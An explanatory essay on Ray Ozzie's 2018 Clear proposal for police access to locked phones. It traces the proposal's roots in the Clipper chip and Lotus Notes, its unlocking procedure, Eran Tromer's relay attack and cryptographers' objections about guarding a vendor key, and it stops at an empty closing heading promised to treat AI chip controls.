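# Ray Ozzie's 2018 Clear proposal and its lessons for vendor-held controls on AI chips

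## Where the Clear proposal came from

Clear is a design for giving police a way into locked phones. Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect of Microsoft, had worked out its basis by early 2016. The public learned of it in April 2018 from *Cracking the Crypto War*, an article by the journalist Steven Levy in Wired magazine. Under Clear, each phone maker would keep a private key able to unlock any phone it had made. The maker would use the key on one phone at a time, and only when police had the phone and a court's permission to search it. Specialists call this kind of arrangement exceptional access, meaning a built-in way for authorities with legal permission to read encrypted data without the owner's help.

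Several well-known cryptographers responded that the design was incomplete and unsafe. Their argument about phones raised a broader question: can a company hold a power over every device it has sold and prevent anyone else from using that power? Policymakers now face the same question about AI chips. The chip maker Nvidia has cited an earlier scheme, the Clipper chip, in arguing against built-in controls.

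### Keys, signatures and escrow

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore it. In public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, keys come in linked pairs. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key. Engineers often use a public key to encrypt another key, which they call wrapping, and whoever holds the matching private key can later recover the wrapped key.

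The owner of a key pair can also use the private key to sign a file, and anyone with the public key can then check that the file is genuine and unaltered. Phone makers sign their system software this way, and each phone uses the maker's public key to check new software. Ozzie (2017) explains in his patent application, *Providing Low Risk Exceptional Access*, that the phone generally stores this public key in read-only memory. The matching private key is called the code-signing key. A thief who could use it could sign a malicious update that the maker's phones would accept as genuine.

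Companies therefore keep such keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that stores private keys and uses them without releasing them. Levy writes that an HSM usually sits in a vault in a specially protected building, secured by a biometric lock and a smartcard.

In key escrow, a third party holds, or can recover, the keys to other people's encrypted data. The US government tried to build it into ordinary products in the 1990s, and that effort has influenced later attempts.

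### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted phone calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement that would let the government decrypt calls. The Clinton administration announced the result, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, gives an insider's account in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

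Each chip had its own "unit key", and the government kept a copy split into two shares, each held by a different agency. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, the key for that call (encrypted with the unit key) and a 16-bit checksum. Agents tapping the line would read the serial number, collect both shares, rebuild the unit key and use it to decrypt the key for the call. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a block that passed its checks.

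Blaze found the weakness in those checks. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try made-up blocks until the chip accepted one, which would take roughly that many attempts. The accepted block would contain nothing useful to a wiretapper, so the user could have the NSA's strong cipher without the escrow. The flaw defeated the government's purpose in building the chip, but it did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers. The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page in 1994.

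Levy credits this discovery with killing Clipper. Blaze is more modest about its effect, and probably closer to the truth. He argues that a more secure chip would have failed too, because a growing database of everyone's keys was a very attractive target and because Clipper required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. By the end of the decade, the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed the export rules it had used to promote the scheme.

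### Ozzie and the 24 bits

Ozzie became involved through those export rules. He had created Lotus Notes, a program that gave businesses internet-style communication when the internet barely existed. US law treated encryption software as a munition, and exporters generally could not sell products with keys longer than 40 bits. By the mid-1990s, a 40-bit key offered little protection. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) mentions a company that reported breaking one in under eight days on a single $83,000 computer.

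Ozzie announced a compromise at a security conference in San Francisco on 17 January 1996. According to *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996), a copy of the announcement posted to a mailing list, the export edition of Notes would use 64-bit keys but give the US government exclusive access to 24 of the bits. Kaufman (1996) explained in *Re: Lotus Notes* that the program encrypted 24 bits of each key that protected confidential data, using a public key supplied by the government, and attached the result to the data. The government could decrypt those 24 bits and then search the remaining 2^40 (about a trillion) possibilities, while an ordinary attacker faced 2^64, about 17 million times as many.

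Kaufman also addressed the problem that had undone Clipper. The receiving program had the full key, so it could recompute the attached field and reject any message in which the field was missing or wrong. This was a much better check than Clipper's 16-bit checksum, though Kaufman conceded that someone who altered the software at both ends could still bypass it.

Ozzie disliked the arrangement. He called it a "pragmatic short-term solution" and kept arguing for strong encryption without such limits. Some customers disliked it more than he did. Laurin and Froste reported in *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A* (1997) that users of the weakened program included 349 members of Sweden's parliament and 15,000 employees of its tax agency. Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA public-key system, said in his 2018 talk *On "exceptional access"* that the NSA held the government's key.

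Clear works in much the same way. In both schemes, a program encrypts a secret with someone else's public key and stores the result beside the data, so nobody has to maintain a database of keys like Clipper's. The NSA held the private key in the 1996 scheme, whereas the phone maker would hold it in Clear. Between the two, Ozzie worked at IBM, which had bought Notes, and then at Microsoft, where he was chief technical officer before he succeeded Bill Gates as chief software architect. He came away familiar with how large companies manage their keys and inclined to trust them with the one Clear requires.

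### Phones that their makers could not open

After Clipper, the argument went quiet for more than a decade, until phones revived it. According to *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2018), Apple began securing the data on iPhones in 2011 to protect people whose phones were lost or stolen, and Google did the same for Android several years later. The decisive change came in September 2014 with Apple's iOS 8, which by default encrypted data on the phone under the owner's passcode. Such phones derive the encryption key from the passcode and a secret unique to the device, and the maker has no copy of either.

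Rayman (2014), in *Apple: We Can't Give Your iPhone Data to the Government*, quotes Apple as saying publicly that it "cannot bypass your passcode" and so could not answer warrants for data on phones running iOS 8. This limit did not apply to copies of data on Apple's iCloud servers. MacRumors' *Apple Reiterates Inability to Unlock iOS Devices Running iOS 8 or Higher* (2015) reported that a year later the company told a court it could still get into the 10 percent of its devices that ran older software, but not the rest. Levy traces the change to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, after which the big technology companies began to count the US government among their attackers.

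James Comey, then director of the FBI, began calling for exceptional access. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015), the best-known reply, was published that July by 15 computer scientists and security experts, many of whom had studied key escrow together in 1997. It gave three general reasons against exceptional access. First, exceptional access would reverse good practice, above all "forward secrecy", in which systems delete keys right after use so that a later theft reveals nothing. Second, it would add complexity, which makes flaws more likely. Third, it would create concentrated targets, since anyone who stole the access credentials could read whatever the police could. The experts thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle, because if American police had such access, other governments would demand it too.

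The paper's conclusion was conditional, although Levy sums up the cryptographers' response as a flat statement that it can't be done. The paper calls the demands of the day "unworkable in practice", but Abelson and colleagues also complained that officials had never stated their requirements precisely enough to analyse. They urged legislators to reject exceptional access in the absence of a concrete technical proposal, which left room for somebody to offer one. The forward-secrecy objection also concerns messages in transit and has little bearing on data stored in a locked phone, which is where Ozzie would concentrate.

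On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized Farook's iPhone 5c the next day. Guessing the passcode was risky because the phone imposed delays after wrong guesses and could erase its data after ten, according to *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) by the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. On 16 February 2016, prosecutors obtained an order requiring Apple to help.

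The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of iOS that lacked those protections and accepted passcode guesses electronically, at a computer's speed. Apple refused. It argued in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) that such software could unlock any iPhone in someone's physical possession, and that nobody could guarantee it would be used on only one phone. The FBI could not easily do this without Apple, because iPhones accept only system software signed by Apple. Apple's code-signing key therefore already gave the company some power over phones it had sold, whether or not it wanted to use that power.

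No court settled the dispute. On 20 March a contractor showed FBI leaders a way into the phone, and on 28 March the government told the court that it had the data and no longer needed Apple. The contractor, which reportedly received $900,000, was the Australian company Azimuth Security, as Schneier (2021) noted in *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist's iPhone*, citing a Washington Post investigation. Many people had suspected the Israeli firm Cellebrite. The Inspector General also reported that when prosecutors went to court, the head of one FBI unit had only just begun asking contractors for help, and knew of one that was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution.

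### From a patent filing to Wired

Ozzie filed his first provisional patent application on 18 March 2016, two days before that demonstration. The European Patent Office's *Providing Low Risk Exceptional Access* (2020) confirms the date. A second filing, in August, extended the idea to live communications, and the full application of February 2017 also covered messages. The proposal he took to the experts covered only data stored on phones.

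Ozzie at first showed Clear privately, under an informal promise of secrecy. Levy reports that Ozzie went first to Microsoft, in September 2016, where Bill Gates was enthusiastic and Turing Award winner Butler Lampson found the approach "completely reasonable". Apple, Google and Facebook had no interest in voluntarily adopting any form of exceptional access. Police and intelligence officials were more receptive. A National Academies committee was studying encryption policy at the time but was not set up to evaluate particular schemes. Bellovin and colleagues recount that an ad hoc group of technical experts therefore met Ozzie in May 2017 to discuss the design.

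In January 2018 Ozzie presented Clear to about 15 academics at Columbia University, where the cryptographer Eran Tromer said he had found a way to trick the procedure. Meanwhile, as the political debate intensified, Christopher Wray, Comey's successor at the FBI, was saying that the bureau had been unable to get into 7,775 devices in 2017. That figure later proved badly inflated, and Rivest puts the true number at 1,000 to 2,000 at most. Levy's article was published in April.

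Clear was less novel than the publicity suggested. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found little in it that was fundamentally new, and NSA employees had told Ozzie that the agency once came up with something almost identical. Clear differed from Clipper mainly in that companies, rather than the government, would hold the key. Ozzie argued that everyone who owns a phone already depends on its maker to guard the code-signing key, and that the maker could protect a second private key, the vendor key, with the same defences without adding any weakness that makers do not already manage. His patent application states that the method does not need key escrow. That is true if escrow means a store of copied keys, but in this debate the term usually includes the power to recover keys, which would make Clear key escrow with the phone maker as the agent.

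Ozzie's aim was limited to rebutting the technical objection so that people could argue about the policy. When an engineer at one of the technology companies took offence at the proposal, Ozzie replied that he was not telling the company to adopt it: "I'm trying to refute the argument that it can't be done." Levy adds that Ozzie was not trying to supply a full legal and technological framework, and that he admitted he did not have all the answers, including what would happen when authoritarian governments demanded the same service.

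One sound design would have been enough for that. Levy wrote that Ozzie felt he had taken a step towards it at Columbia. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who was in the room, argued in his blog post *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (25 April 2018) that the meeting supported the opposite conclusion, citing the flaw that Tromer had found.

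## How Clear would unlock a phone, and how the procedure could be tricked

Tromer's attack works even when the police and the phone maker follow Clear's rules exactly. *Providing low risk exceptional access with verification of device possession* (Ozzie, 2020) describes those rules most fully. It is a US patent that Ozzie applied for on 28 February 2018, extending his application of a year earlier. The patent and the earlier application both contain many optional variants of one basic procedure.

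### The unlocking procedure

Call the maker's public key P, the matching vendor key V, and the secret that unlocks the phone's data K. At some point after the owner has first unlocked the phone, its system software computes the wrapped key, W:

W = Enc(P; K, D)

D stands for details that identify the phone, such as its IMEI (a number unique to each handset) and its WiFi and Bluetooth addresses. The phone keeps W in an unencrypted part of its storage that ordinary apps cannot alter, and recomputes it only if K changes.

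Police who have seized the phone tap a special area of the lock screen, and the phone displays W as a QR code. They photograph the code and send it to the maker with their legal request. The maker's lawyers check that the request is genuine and that the right authority issued it, and they can contest it. If they accept it, trusted employees submit W to the HSM that holds V, and the HSM recovers K. The maker emails K to the police as a second QR code. An officer shows this code to the seized phone's camera, and K unlocks only that phone.

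Ozzie saw it as an advantage that police never have to ship the phone to its maker. But this also means the maker never examines the phone it is helping to unlock, and Tromer's attack depends on that.

Once unlocked, the phone freezes to preserve the evidence. Its radios stop working permanently, its clock returns to the moment of unlocking at every restart, and the software diverts any attempted change to temporary memory so that the stored data stays unchanged. In the patent, Ozzie treats this freeze as optional and relies on the system software to enforce it. At Columbia, he described a more drastic step in which the phone bricks itself, meaning that it can never return to normal use. Levy writes that a special chip inside the phone "blows itself up", while Bellovin writes in *An Evaluation of the Ozzie Proposal*, an undated set of slides, that the phone blows an internal fuse.

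Accounts of Clear disagree about what K is. In the patents it is a key that directly or indirectly encrypts the phone's storage, and Bellovin and colleagues describe it the same way. Levy calls it a secret PIN that the phone generates when its owner activates it. The Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green, who revised his post after hearing from Ozzie, calls it an equivalent passcode, which opens the phone but is not necessarily the passcode the user chose (Green (2018), in *A few thoughts on Ray Ozzie's "Clear" Proposal*). In the Cato Institute commentary and Dark Reading's *Risky Business*, the phone encrypts the user's own passcode. Ozzie may be partly responsible, since Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal*, an opinion piece for Ars Technica, complained that he had changed the scheme several times since first presenting it.

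Someone with a storage key could decrypt a copy of the phone's memory on any computer, whereas a PIN may be useful only on the phone that accepts it. One variant in the patents reduces this difference with a secure processor, a separate chip that protects keys and enforces rules even if the main software is compromised. The chip first encrypts K with a secret unique to that phone, and the software then encrypts the result with P to produce W. When the maker decrypts W, it gets a value that only that chip can turn back into K.

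### The argument over the word "escrow"

Ozzie's claim that Clear does not need key escrow is true only if escrow means storing copies of keys, as in Clipper. In both documents, he objects that escrow standards vary, that key holders can be coerced, and that their motives can change.

Ozzie's critics use the word "escrow" more broadly. Green considers the scheme straightforward key escrow except for the bricking, and Pfefferkorn (2018) uses the term in her title, *Ray Ozzie's Key-Escrow Proposal Does Not Solve the Encryption Debate*. The Cato Institute commentary defines escrow as a manufacturer holding either a master key or a database of keys, and V is a master key. Schneier (2018), in *Ray Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor*, calls Clear the same escrow scheme that people have discussed for decades, but he describes a database with a separate private key for every device, which is not the design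 in the patents. Stefan Savage, a researcher sympathetic to lawful access who was working on a similar problem, also used the term. His *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018) proposes "passcode self-escrow", which stores a copy of the passcode on the phone itself.

Ozzie's own complaints about escrow support the critics, since a government can coerce a phone maker too, and the maker's motives can change. But his usage reflects a real difference between Clear and Clipper. A thief who copied Clipper's database could decrypt any tapped call made with a Clipper chip, while a thief who stole V would still need W, which normally means getting hold of the phone.

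### Calls and messages

The parts of the patents that deal with live calls and messages lack that protection. In these parts, each phone would keep a "timed key table", a list of random keys that each cover a set period. Ozzie's example has nine weekly keys, from week 48 of 2017 to week 3 of 2018.

When a call begins, the two devices agree on a master secret, M, that protects it. The phone encrypts M with the current week's key and encrypts the whole table with P. It then sends both results openly across the network, for instance in a packet addressed to the other party, so that anyone tapping the line will record them. Some messaging apps, including those built on the Signal protocol, change keys too often for this, so the phone instead encrypts each message's key with the weekly key and attaches the result to the message.

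Investigators send the encrypted table to the maker with their warrant. The maker decrypts the table and returns only the keys for the weeks that the warrant covers. With those keys the investigators recover M, and then the call. They can keep decrypting new calls until the last of those weeks ends, without asking the maker again. The maker never handles the calls and can refuse to hand over keys for other weeks. However, each key works for a whole week, even if the warrant covers only one day.

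In this version the police do not need to seize a phone and no phone is bricked, so the person under surveillance gets no warning. The design would also let anyone who obtained V decrypt old traffic they had recorded, which forward secrecy is meant to prevent.

Critics assessed only the scheme for stored data. Bellovin and colleagues noted that an owner could get around it simply by installing an app that adds its own layer of encryption, which K would not remove.

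### Tromer's relay attack

Suppose that Maria, a company executive, keeps trade secrets on her phone. A thief steals the phone but cannot get past the passcode. Tromer, in *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol*, which Bellovin posted on his blog in May 2018, explains how the thief could get the police to help:

1. The thief opens the unlock screen on Maria's phone and copies the QR code containing her W.
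2. The thief programs a second phone, the decoy, to display Maria's code instead of its own.
3. The thief leaves the decoy where police are likely to take an interest in it, such as a staged crime scene or a spot near a foreign embassy.
4. Police seize the decoy, obtain a warrant to search it, photograph the code and send it to the maker, which returns Maria's K.
5. An officer shows K to the decoy. The decoy transmits it to the thief, who shows it to Maria's phone.

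Maria's phone then unlocks for the thief, while the decoy can show the police invented contents so that nothing looks wrong. This is a relay attack, in which one device passes off another device's messages as its own. The warrant is real and the thief does not break any encryption. The attack works because nothing in the procedure proves that the code on the screen belongs to the phone in the officer's hand.

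The thief could easily get a decoy by buying a phone without Clear or building one from ordinary parts. If the law required Clear on every phone, the thief could jailbreak one, which means removing the maker's restrictions on its software. Tromer observed that people usually found ways to jailbreak Apple's phones soon after each software update.

Jailbreaking causes a second problem, because Clear relies on owners being unable to tamper with the unlocking function on their phones. A suspect could presumably replace W with random digits, and the police would discover this only when the maker failed to decrypt it. In Lotus Notes, the recipient's software could detect some tampering of this kind, but a locked phone has no recipient to check W in advance.

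The thief has to repeat the whole attack for each phone. Tromer thought this limit would be little comfort to someone who had lost company secrets or cryptocurrency. Bellovin and colleagues expected the attack to suit organised crime better than secret searches, such as those at a border, because the owner would get back a phone that no longer worked. They were unsure whether a searcher could hide this by restoring all the data to a replacement phone.

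Bellovin was among the specialists who had met Ozzie in May 2017. "None of us spotted the flaw," he says in his slides. Tromer found it while Ozzie was still presenting. According to Levy, Ozzie conceded the flaw but said it could be fixed. Bellovin and colleagues replied in their opinion piece that fixing it would be difficult. The episode is weak evidence that no scheme of this kind can be safe, but much better evidence that a favourable hearing from a few experts does not establish a scheme's safety.

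Tromer also objected more broadly that Clear requires investigators to switch on a seized phone, believe what it displays and carry its request to one of the most sensitive systems the maker has. Forensic examiners avoid switching on a seized computer in an uncontrolled way. They copy its storage and study the copy on a machine they trust. A phone that a criminal has prepared could also record investigators' conversations or even steal keys from their computers. Bellovin adds that a malicious QR code could attack the maker's own equipment, and compares this to a flaw that let a malicious fax take over a fax machine.

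### Checking that police have the phone

Ozzie's February 2018 patent application, filed after the Columbia meeting, includes a check that the police really have the phone. The claims and summary of his 2017 application contain no such step. He does not say in the patent whether Tromer's attack prompted the addition.

While the phone displays W, it broadcasts a signal over WiFi and Bluetooth. Police use a scanner to read the addresses of the phone's radios and enter them on the request form. The maker decrypts W and compares the addresses inside it with those on the form. This would catch the simplest version of the decoy trick, because W would contain the addresses of Maria's phone but the police would have recorded the decoy's.

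A more careful thief could probably copy the addresses too, because Maria's phone would start broadcasting them as soon as the thief opened its unlock screen. Software can make many devices transmit under a chosen address, so the decoy could show Maria's code and broadcast the matching addresses, and the maker would find nothing wrong. This is an inference from the patent, not a tested attack. Bellovin's slides are consistent with it, since he includes the broadcasts in his description of Clear and then describes Tromer's attack without suggesting that the broadcasts would stop it.

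Copying would not work if the phone had to prove that it held a secret. Green says Ozzie had suggested a challenge and response, in which the phone and the maker would exchange messages to confirm that the police had the phone. For example, the maker might send a new random number, which the phone would sign with a private key that never leaves the device. The thief could not reuse an old answer, but could still relay the new one. The decoy would forward the number to an accomplice holding Maria's phone and pass back the signature, so the maker would know that Maria's phone had answered, but not where it was.

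Tromer therefore says that authentication protocols would need support from physical measures. Tamper-resistant hardware would make a convincing decoy harder to build, and timing the replies could reveal a relay, because relaying a message adds a delay. He says such a combination might work but calls it "a difficult challenge" that would need careful design and review and would make the system more costly and fragile. Police could instead open the phone inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, but Tromer describes these as notoriously difficult, unwieldy and expensive. Police would presumably also have to keep the phone shielded afterwards, since a decoy could store K and transmit it later.

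### What bricking is for

Ozzie intended bricking to preserve evidence and to prevent secret surveillance, since owners would notice that their phones no longer worked. Bellovin and colleagues expected that police would have to pay several hundred dollars to replace each phone, because the US Constitution forbids taking private property for public use without compensation. Readers of Green's post worried that malware might trigger bricking on thousands of phones and let criminals extort the maker. Another reader answered that malware with that much access could already disable a phone in other ways.

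Green thought it mattered more that bricking was, as far as he could tell, almost the only way anyone might detect the theft of V. A thief could use a stolen copy to decrypt wrapped keys without the maker knowing, so the first sign of the theft might be a phone that had bricked itself when no court had authorised a search.

The mechanism therefore has to work even against a skilled attacker, and Green doubted that anyone could build it. It needs a secure processor that can permanently stop an unlocked phone from returning to normal use, and he wrote that such a processor "does not currently exist". His evidence was the chip Apple had put in its phones since 2013, which counts wrong passcode guesses, imposes delays and can destroy the phone's keys. By April 2018 two companies, Cellebrite and Grayshift, were selling police ways into locked iPhones, and Green concluded that both had found software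 flaws that let them disable the chip's protections.

The tools were inexpensive. Green put the price at $3,000 to $5,000 per phone, or about $15,000 to buy an unlocking device outright. Bellovin and colleagues reported that Grayshift's GrayKey cost $15,000 for 300 phones or $30,000 for unlimited use online. Zinkus, Jois and Green (2021) later wrote in *SoK* that GrayKey appears to break in through an iPhone's charging port or wireless connections and then guess the passcode.

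Green's comparison is not exact. Apple's chip kept a count that an attacker might reset or bypass, whereas Ozzie proposed blowing a fuse, which nobody can restore. But in Green's description, the operating system still has to read the fuse and disable the phone if it has blown. An attacker could try to prevent the fuse from blowing or alter the software that reads it. Green concluded only that anyone whose proposal depends on an unbreakable lock has to show how to build it, which Ozzie had not done.

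The advantage was still shifting between phone makers and unlocking companies in 2026. Cellebrite (2026) announced support for the iPhone 17 and iOS 26. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Police forensic tools may bypass key phone security feature* described a GrayKey workaround for the automatic restart that Apple had introduced to hinder such tools. But Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "iPhone"*, noted that the FBI had failed to extract data from a reporter's iPhone that was in Lockdown Mode, an optional high-security setting.

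A thief who had V might not need to defeat the secure processor. One of Green's readers pointed out that Clear deliberately releases the key from the chip's control. If K is the storage key, as in the basic version in the patents, the thief could copy W and the phone's encrypted memory, decrypt W with V and read the data on another computer. The original phone would keep working, and its owner would have no sign that anyone had stolen the vendor key. The variant in which the chip first encrypts K with its own secret would prevent this attack for as long as the chip kept that secret.

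## Whether a company could guard the key

Clear depends on the phone maker keeping its vendor key, V, secret. Ozzie argued that this was feasible because Apple already guards a code-signing key that could endanger about a billion devices. Apple's customers live with that risk, so he reasoned that V would create no new kind of risk. SecurityWeek reported that Rod Rosenstein, then US deputy attorney general, had similarly argued that makers already use a form of key escrow to manage software updates.

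Ozzie was right that the code-signing key is dangerous, as the San Bernardino case had shown. But a second key of the same kind, V, still adds risk. People accept the first with good reason, because without signed updates users would have no good way to get authentic repairs for flaws, according to the Cato Institute commentary. V would give a phone's owner no comparable benefit.

Companies have also guarded signing keys less well than the argument requires. Green wrote in *A few thoughts on Ray Ozzie’s “Clear” Proposal* that such keys leak so often that journalists have a name for the result, "Stuxnet-style code signing". Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, carried valid signatures made with keys that its creators had presumably stolen from software companies. Apple might still keep its key safe, but a law requiring Clear would presumably also cover firms that sell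 cheap phones at thin margins, and Green doubted that all makers could hold off the strongest attackers.

### How often the maker would use the key

Bellovin and colleagues, including the encryption policy specialist Susan Landau, objected that a maker would need V many times a day. Bellovin says in his slides that companies use signing keys only a few times a year, while Green and the Cato commentary suggest about once a month. Companies schedule these signing sessions in advance, so they can take extra precautions. Bellovin worried about "routinization", in which people grow careless with a sensitive task because they do it every day. Rivest added that the vault would effectively have to be online.

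The FBI's count of locked phones gives a rough idea of the workload. If the bureau had sent a request for each of the 7,775 devices it reported for 2017, makers would have received about 31 requests per day over a 250-day working year. The later estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 devices gives 4 to 8 per day. Several makers would share these requests. But as Pfefferkorn pointed out, other federal agencies, state and local police and foreign forces would add their own.

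The objection still holds after the correction to the FBI's count. If Apple received only half the requests in the lowest estimate, and none from anyone else, it would have to use V 500 times a year, or twice per working day. It uses its signing key perhaps 12 times a year. Rob Graham, in Errata Security's *No, Ray Ozzie hasn't solved crypto backdoors* (2018), predicted thousands of requests a day from 100,000 agencies around the world. He gave no source for those numbers, but the objection doesn't depend on them.

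The computer scientist Mayank Varia suggested that makers could handle access requests on the same schedule as software updates. Monteiro (2026) finds in *Security Is Not Enough* that this would weaken the frequency objection. At the corrected FBI figures, a monthly session would handle roughly 80 to 170 phones. However, police with an urgent case might wait weeks, and the maker would still have to check every request.

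Frequent use also gives more employees access to the key. An HSM should let them use V without copying it, but Green wrote that researchers kept finding flaws in these machines, and one such flaw could expose V. Even a perfect HSM would decrypt any wrapped key that authorised staff submitted, so a criminal could bribe an employee to unlock a particular phone without stealing V. Stefan Savage, whose design similarly relies on the maker, proposed requiring several people to approve each use and keeping records for auditors. That would make it harder for a dishonest employee to act alone, but it would not stop someone who had extracted V.

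### What a thief could do with it

A thief can exploit a stolen signing key only by putting malicious software on somebody's device. The Cato commentary argued that this makes misuse public by nature, because investigators may find the software and the maker can then revoke the key. Decrypting a wrapped key with V leaves no such software to find. Signed malware aimed at one person could also stay hidden for a long time, but each use of a stolen signing key risks revealing the theft, whereas using V carries that risk only if bricking works.

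Graham compared Clear with Let's Encrypt, a service that issues the certificates browsers use to check websites. It signs hundreds of thousands of certificates with a key in a vault, which seems to support Ozzie, but it also has a safeguard that Clear lacked. If attackers trick the service into issuing false certificates, others can discover and revoke them, which limits the damage. Graham wrote that "nobody would know" if someone stole V.

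Ozzie told Green that makers could replace their keys periodically so that the system would eventually recover from a theft. Green thought this was valuable but was not convinced it would be enough. Clear's design suggests two reasons for doubt. If K stays the same, anyone with the old vendor key could still get K from a copy of W made before the change. And police would want to open phones they had seized before the change, so the maker would have to keep its old keys.

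Bellovin and colleagues considered access keys far more valuable than signing keys for most attacks, because an attacker could use one immediately to open a chosen phone. According to Monteiro, the National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) makes the same point, that a signing key gives a thief only the opportunity to mount an attack. Ozzie had a reasonable answer, because a thief with V would normally still need the phone, and so could not search the phones that millions of people carry. V would be most useful to someone who already held many phones, such as a foreign border agency or a gang dealing in stolen ones.

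The best reply to Ozzie's comparison is that V may be worth more to a thief than a signing key. The Cato commentary defines adequate security as security that costs more to break than the attacker expects to gain. A signing key may become worthless soon after a thief uses it, while V could go on opening phones for years. A vault strong enough for a signing key could therefore be too weak for V, however rarely the maker opened it.

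### What Clear left unspecified

The National Academies report offered a framework for judging any access scheme, with questions about its usefulness to investigators, its effects on security, civil liberties and commerce, its cost, its fit with existing law and its consequences abroad. On 10 May 2018 Bellovin, Blaze, Landau, Rivest and Dan Boneh, a Stanford cryptographer, published their answers to these questions for Clear. Boneh and Landau had served on the committee that wrote the framework.

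Bellovin and colleagues could not estimate how often impostors would request access, because Ozzie had not specified how makers would recognise genuine requests. The United States alone has about 15,000 police agencies that might send them. Emailing K, as the patent proposes, could be another weakness. Graham noted that criminals had stolen millions by intercepting emails about bank transfers and changing the account numbers, which led most banks to demand further verification. Bellovin remarked that if the maker had no sound way to check authority, attackers could steal a phone and send in a forged request, without needing Tromer's trick.

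Other countries would make these checks harder. In his April 2018 post, *Ray Ozzie's Proposal*, Bellovin doubted that Russia or China would accept keys held by an American company in the United States, or that the US government would accept phones that only a Russian or Chinese company could unlock. If each country had its own key, someone would have to decide which one a phone should use. Bellovin and colleagues expected many governments to demand unlocking centres within their borders, as some already did for personal data. American police might then need a foreign centre's help to open a phone seized in the United States. Adam Shostack, writing in Dark Reading, thought makers might have to deal with nearly all 193 members of the United Nations, since anyone can carry an iPhone across a border.

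Shostack also objected to the amount of new software Clear would need. Engineers try to keep the code that a device's security depends on small enough to audit. He estimated that Clear would add at least several thousand lines to it, in parts of the phone that few outsiders can test. Apple could look for mistakes there. Wealthy governments and companies that sell ways into phones could too, but they have little reason to report what they find.

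The five experts used CALEA, the 1994 US law that requires phone companies to build in wiretapping, as a guide to Clear's costs. Congress set aside $500 million to help the companies comply, but that did not cover all their existing equipment, and in 2006 each tap under the law cost police $2,200 on average. Clear's largest running cost would probably be the staff and systems needed to verify requests. An open-source developer would have to run a verification service indefinitely just to release a phone design, and a law that covered only large companies would discourage small ones from growing.

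It was also unclear how much evidence police would gain, since owners could add encryption of their own. Clear would probably have produced useful evidence, though least often from careful criminals. Graham overstated the problem in thinking that anyone who cared would install Signal, leaving police to read the phones of people who believed they were innocent. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) points out that apps such as Signal rely by default on the phone's lock to protect stored messages, so unlocking the phone would generally expose them. To prevent this, a suspect would have to encrypt files separately, and many people never change the default settings.

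Bellovin and colleagues concluded that the answers to most of the framework's questions were "impossible to determine" for Clear and that it would be foolish to legislate on that basis. They accepted that someone might turn the approach into a safe system, but did not find this plausible. This does not prove that Clear would have failed, because Ozzie had not set out to supply a complete system, and they judged it by what a government would need to know before requiring one.

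### Whether more engineering would solve it

Techdirt's *Software Legend Ray Ozzie Thinks He Can Safely Backdoor Encryption* quotes Ozzie's belief that in engineering, "if you think hard enough, you can come up with a solution." The article likens this to the familiar complaint from officials that technologists could solve the problem if they would only "nerd harder". But Ozzie did not claim to have removed every risk. In a reply to Green on Twitter, which Pfefferkorn quotes, he wrote, "This isn't The Answer, nor is there one. It's all risks/tradeoffs."

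Others also wanted to continue the work. Butler Lampson had called the approach reasonable, and Savage and Ernie Brickell, a former chief security officer at Intel, were working on their own ideas. According to Fudzilla, Ozzie, Savage and Brickell joined workshops at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology organised by Daniel Weitzner, who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*. Ozzie said they wanted "constructive dialogue" because the issue would not go away.

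Green denied that cryptographers were unwilling to try. He wrote that they enjoy difficult problems and had built a system to run a sugar-beet auction on encrypted bids. They had considered large-scale key escrow and expected it to fail, given the hardware available and the people who would have to run it. Graham thought Ozzie had solved only the part that experts already understood. Bellovin stressed the need for assurance, meaning good grounds for believing that a system is secure. A design can lack assurance even if nobody has found a flaw in it.

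The two sides were often arguing about different claims. Someone can believe that a safe access system is possible without believing that Clear is one, and can believe both without wanting a law to require it now. Ozzie mainly argued that such a system is possible, and Lampson's endorsement of the general approach does not go much further. Tromer's attack and the lack of a secure processor that could enforce bricking count against Clear as it stood, but a better design might overcome both. The objections about frequent use and undetected theft apply only to systems built around one key that can open millions of phones, including Clear.

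Green came closest to denying that a safe system was possible, but he was making a forecast about existing technology and institutions. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler call the usual argument for impossibility a tautology: giving someone else access makes a system insecure because someone else now has access. Stated that broadly, the argument would also rule out signed updates, which everyone accepts. Joan Feigenbaum, another computer scientist, wrote in 2019, as Monteiro notes, that nobody had shown that every useful form of police access carries unacceptable risk. Still, lawmakers would need evidence that a particular system was safe enough, and Clear's supporters had not supplied it. The doubts about foreign governments and privately added encryption would also remain even if every technical flaw were fixed.

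### Designs that followed

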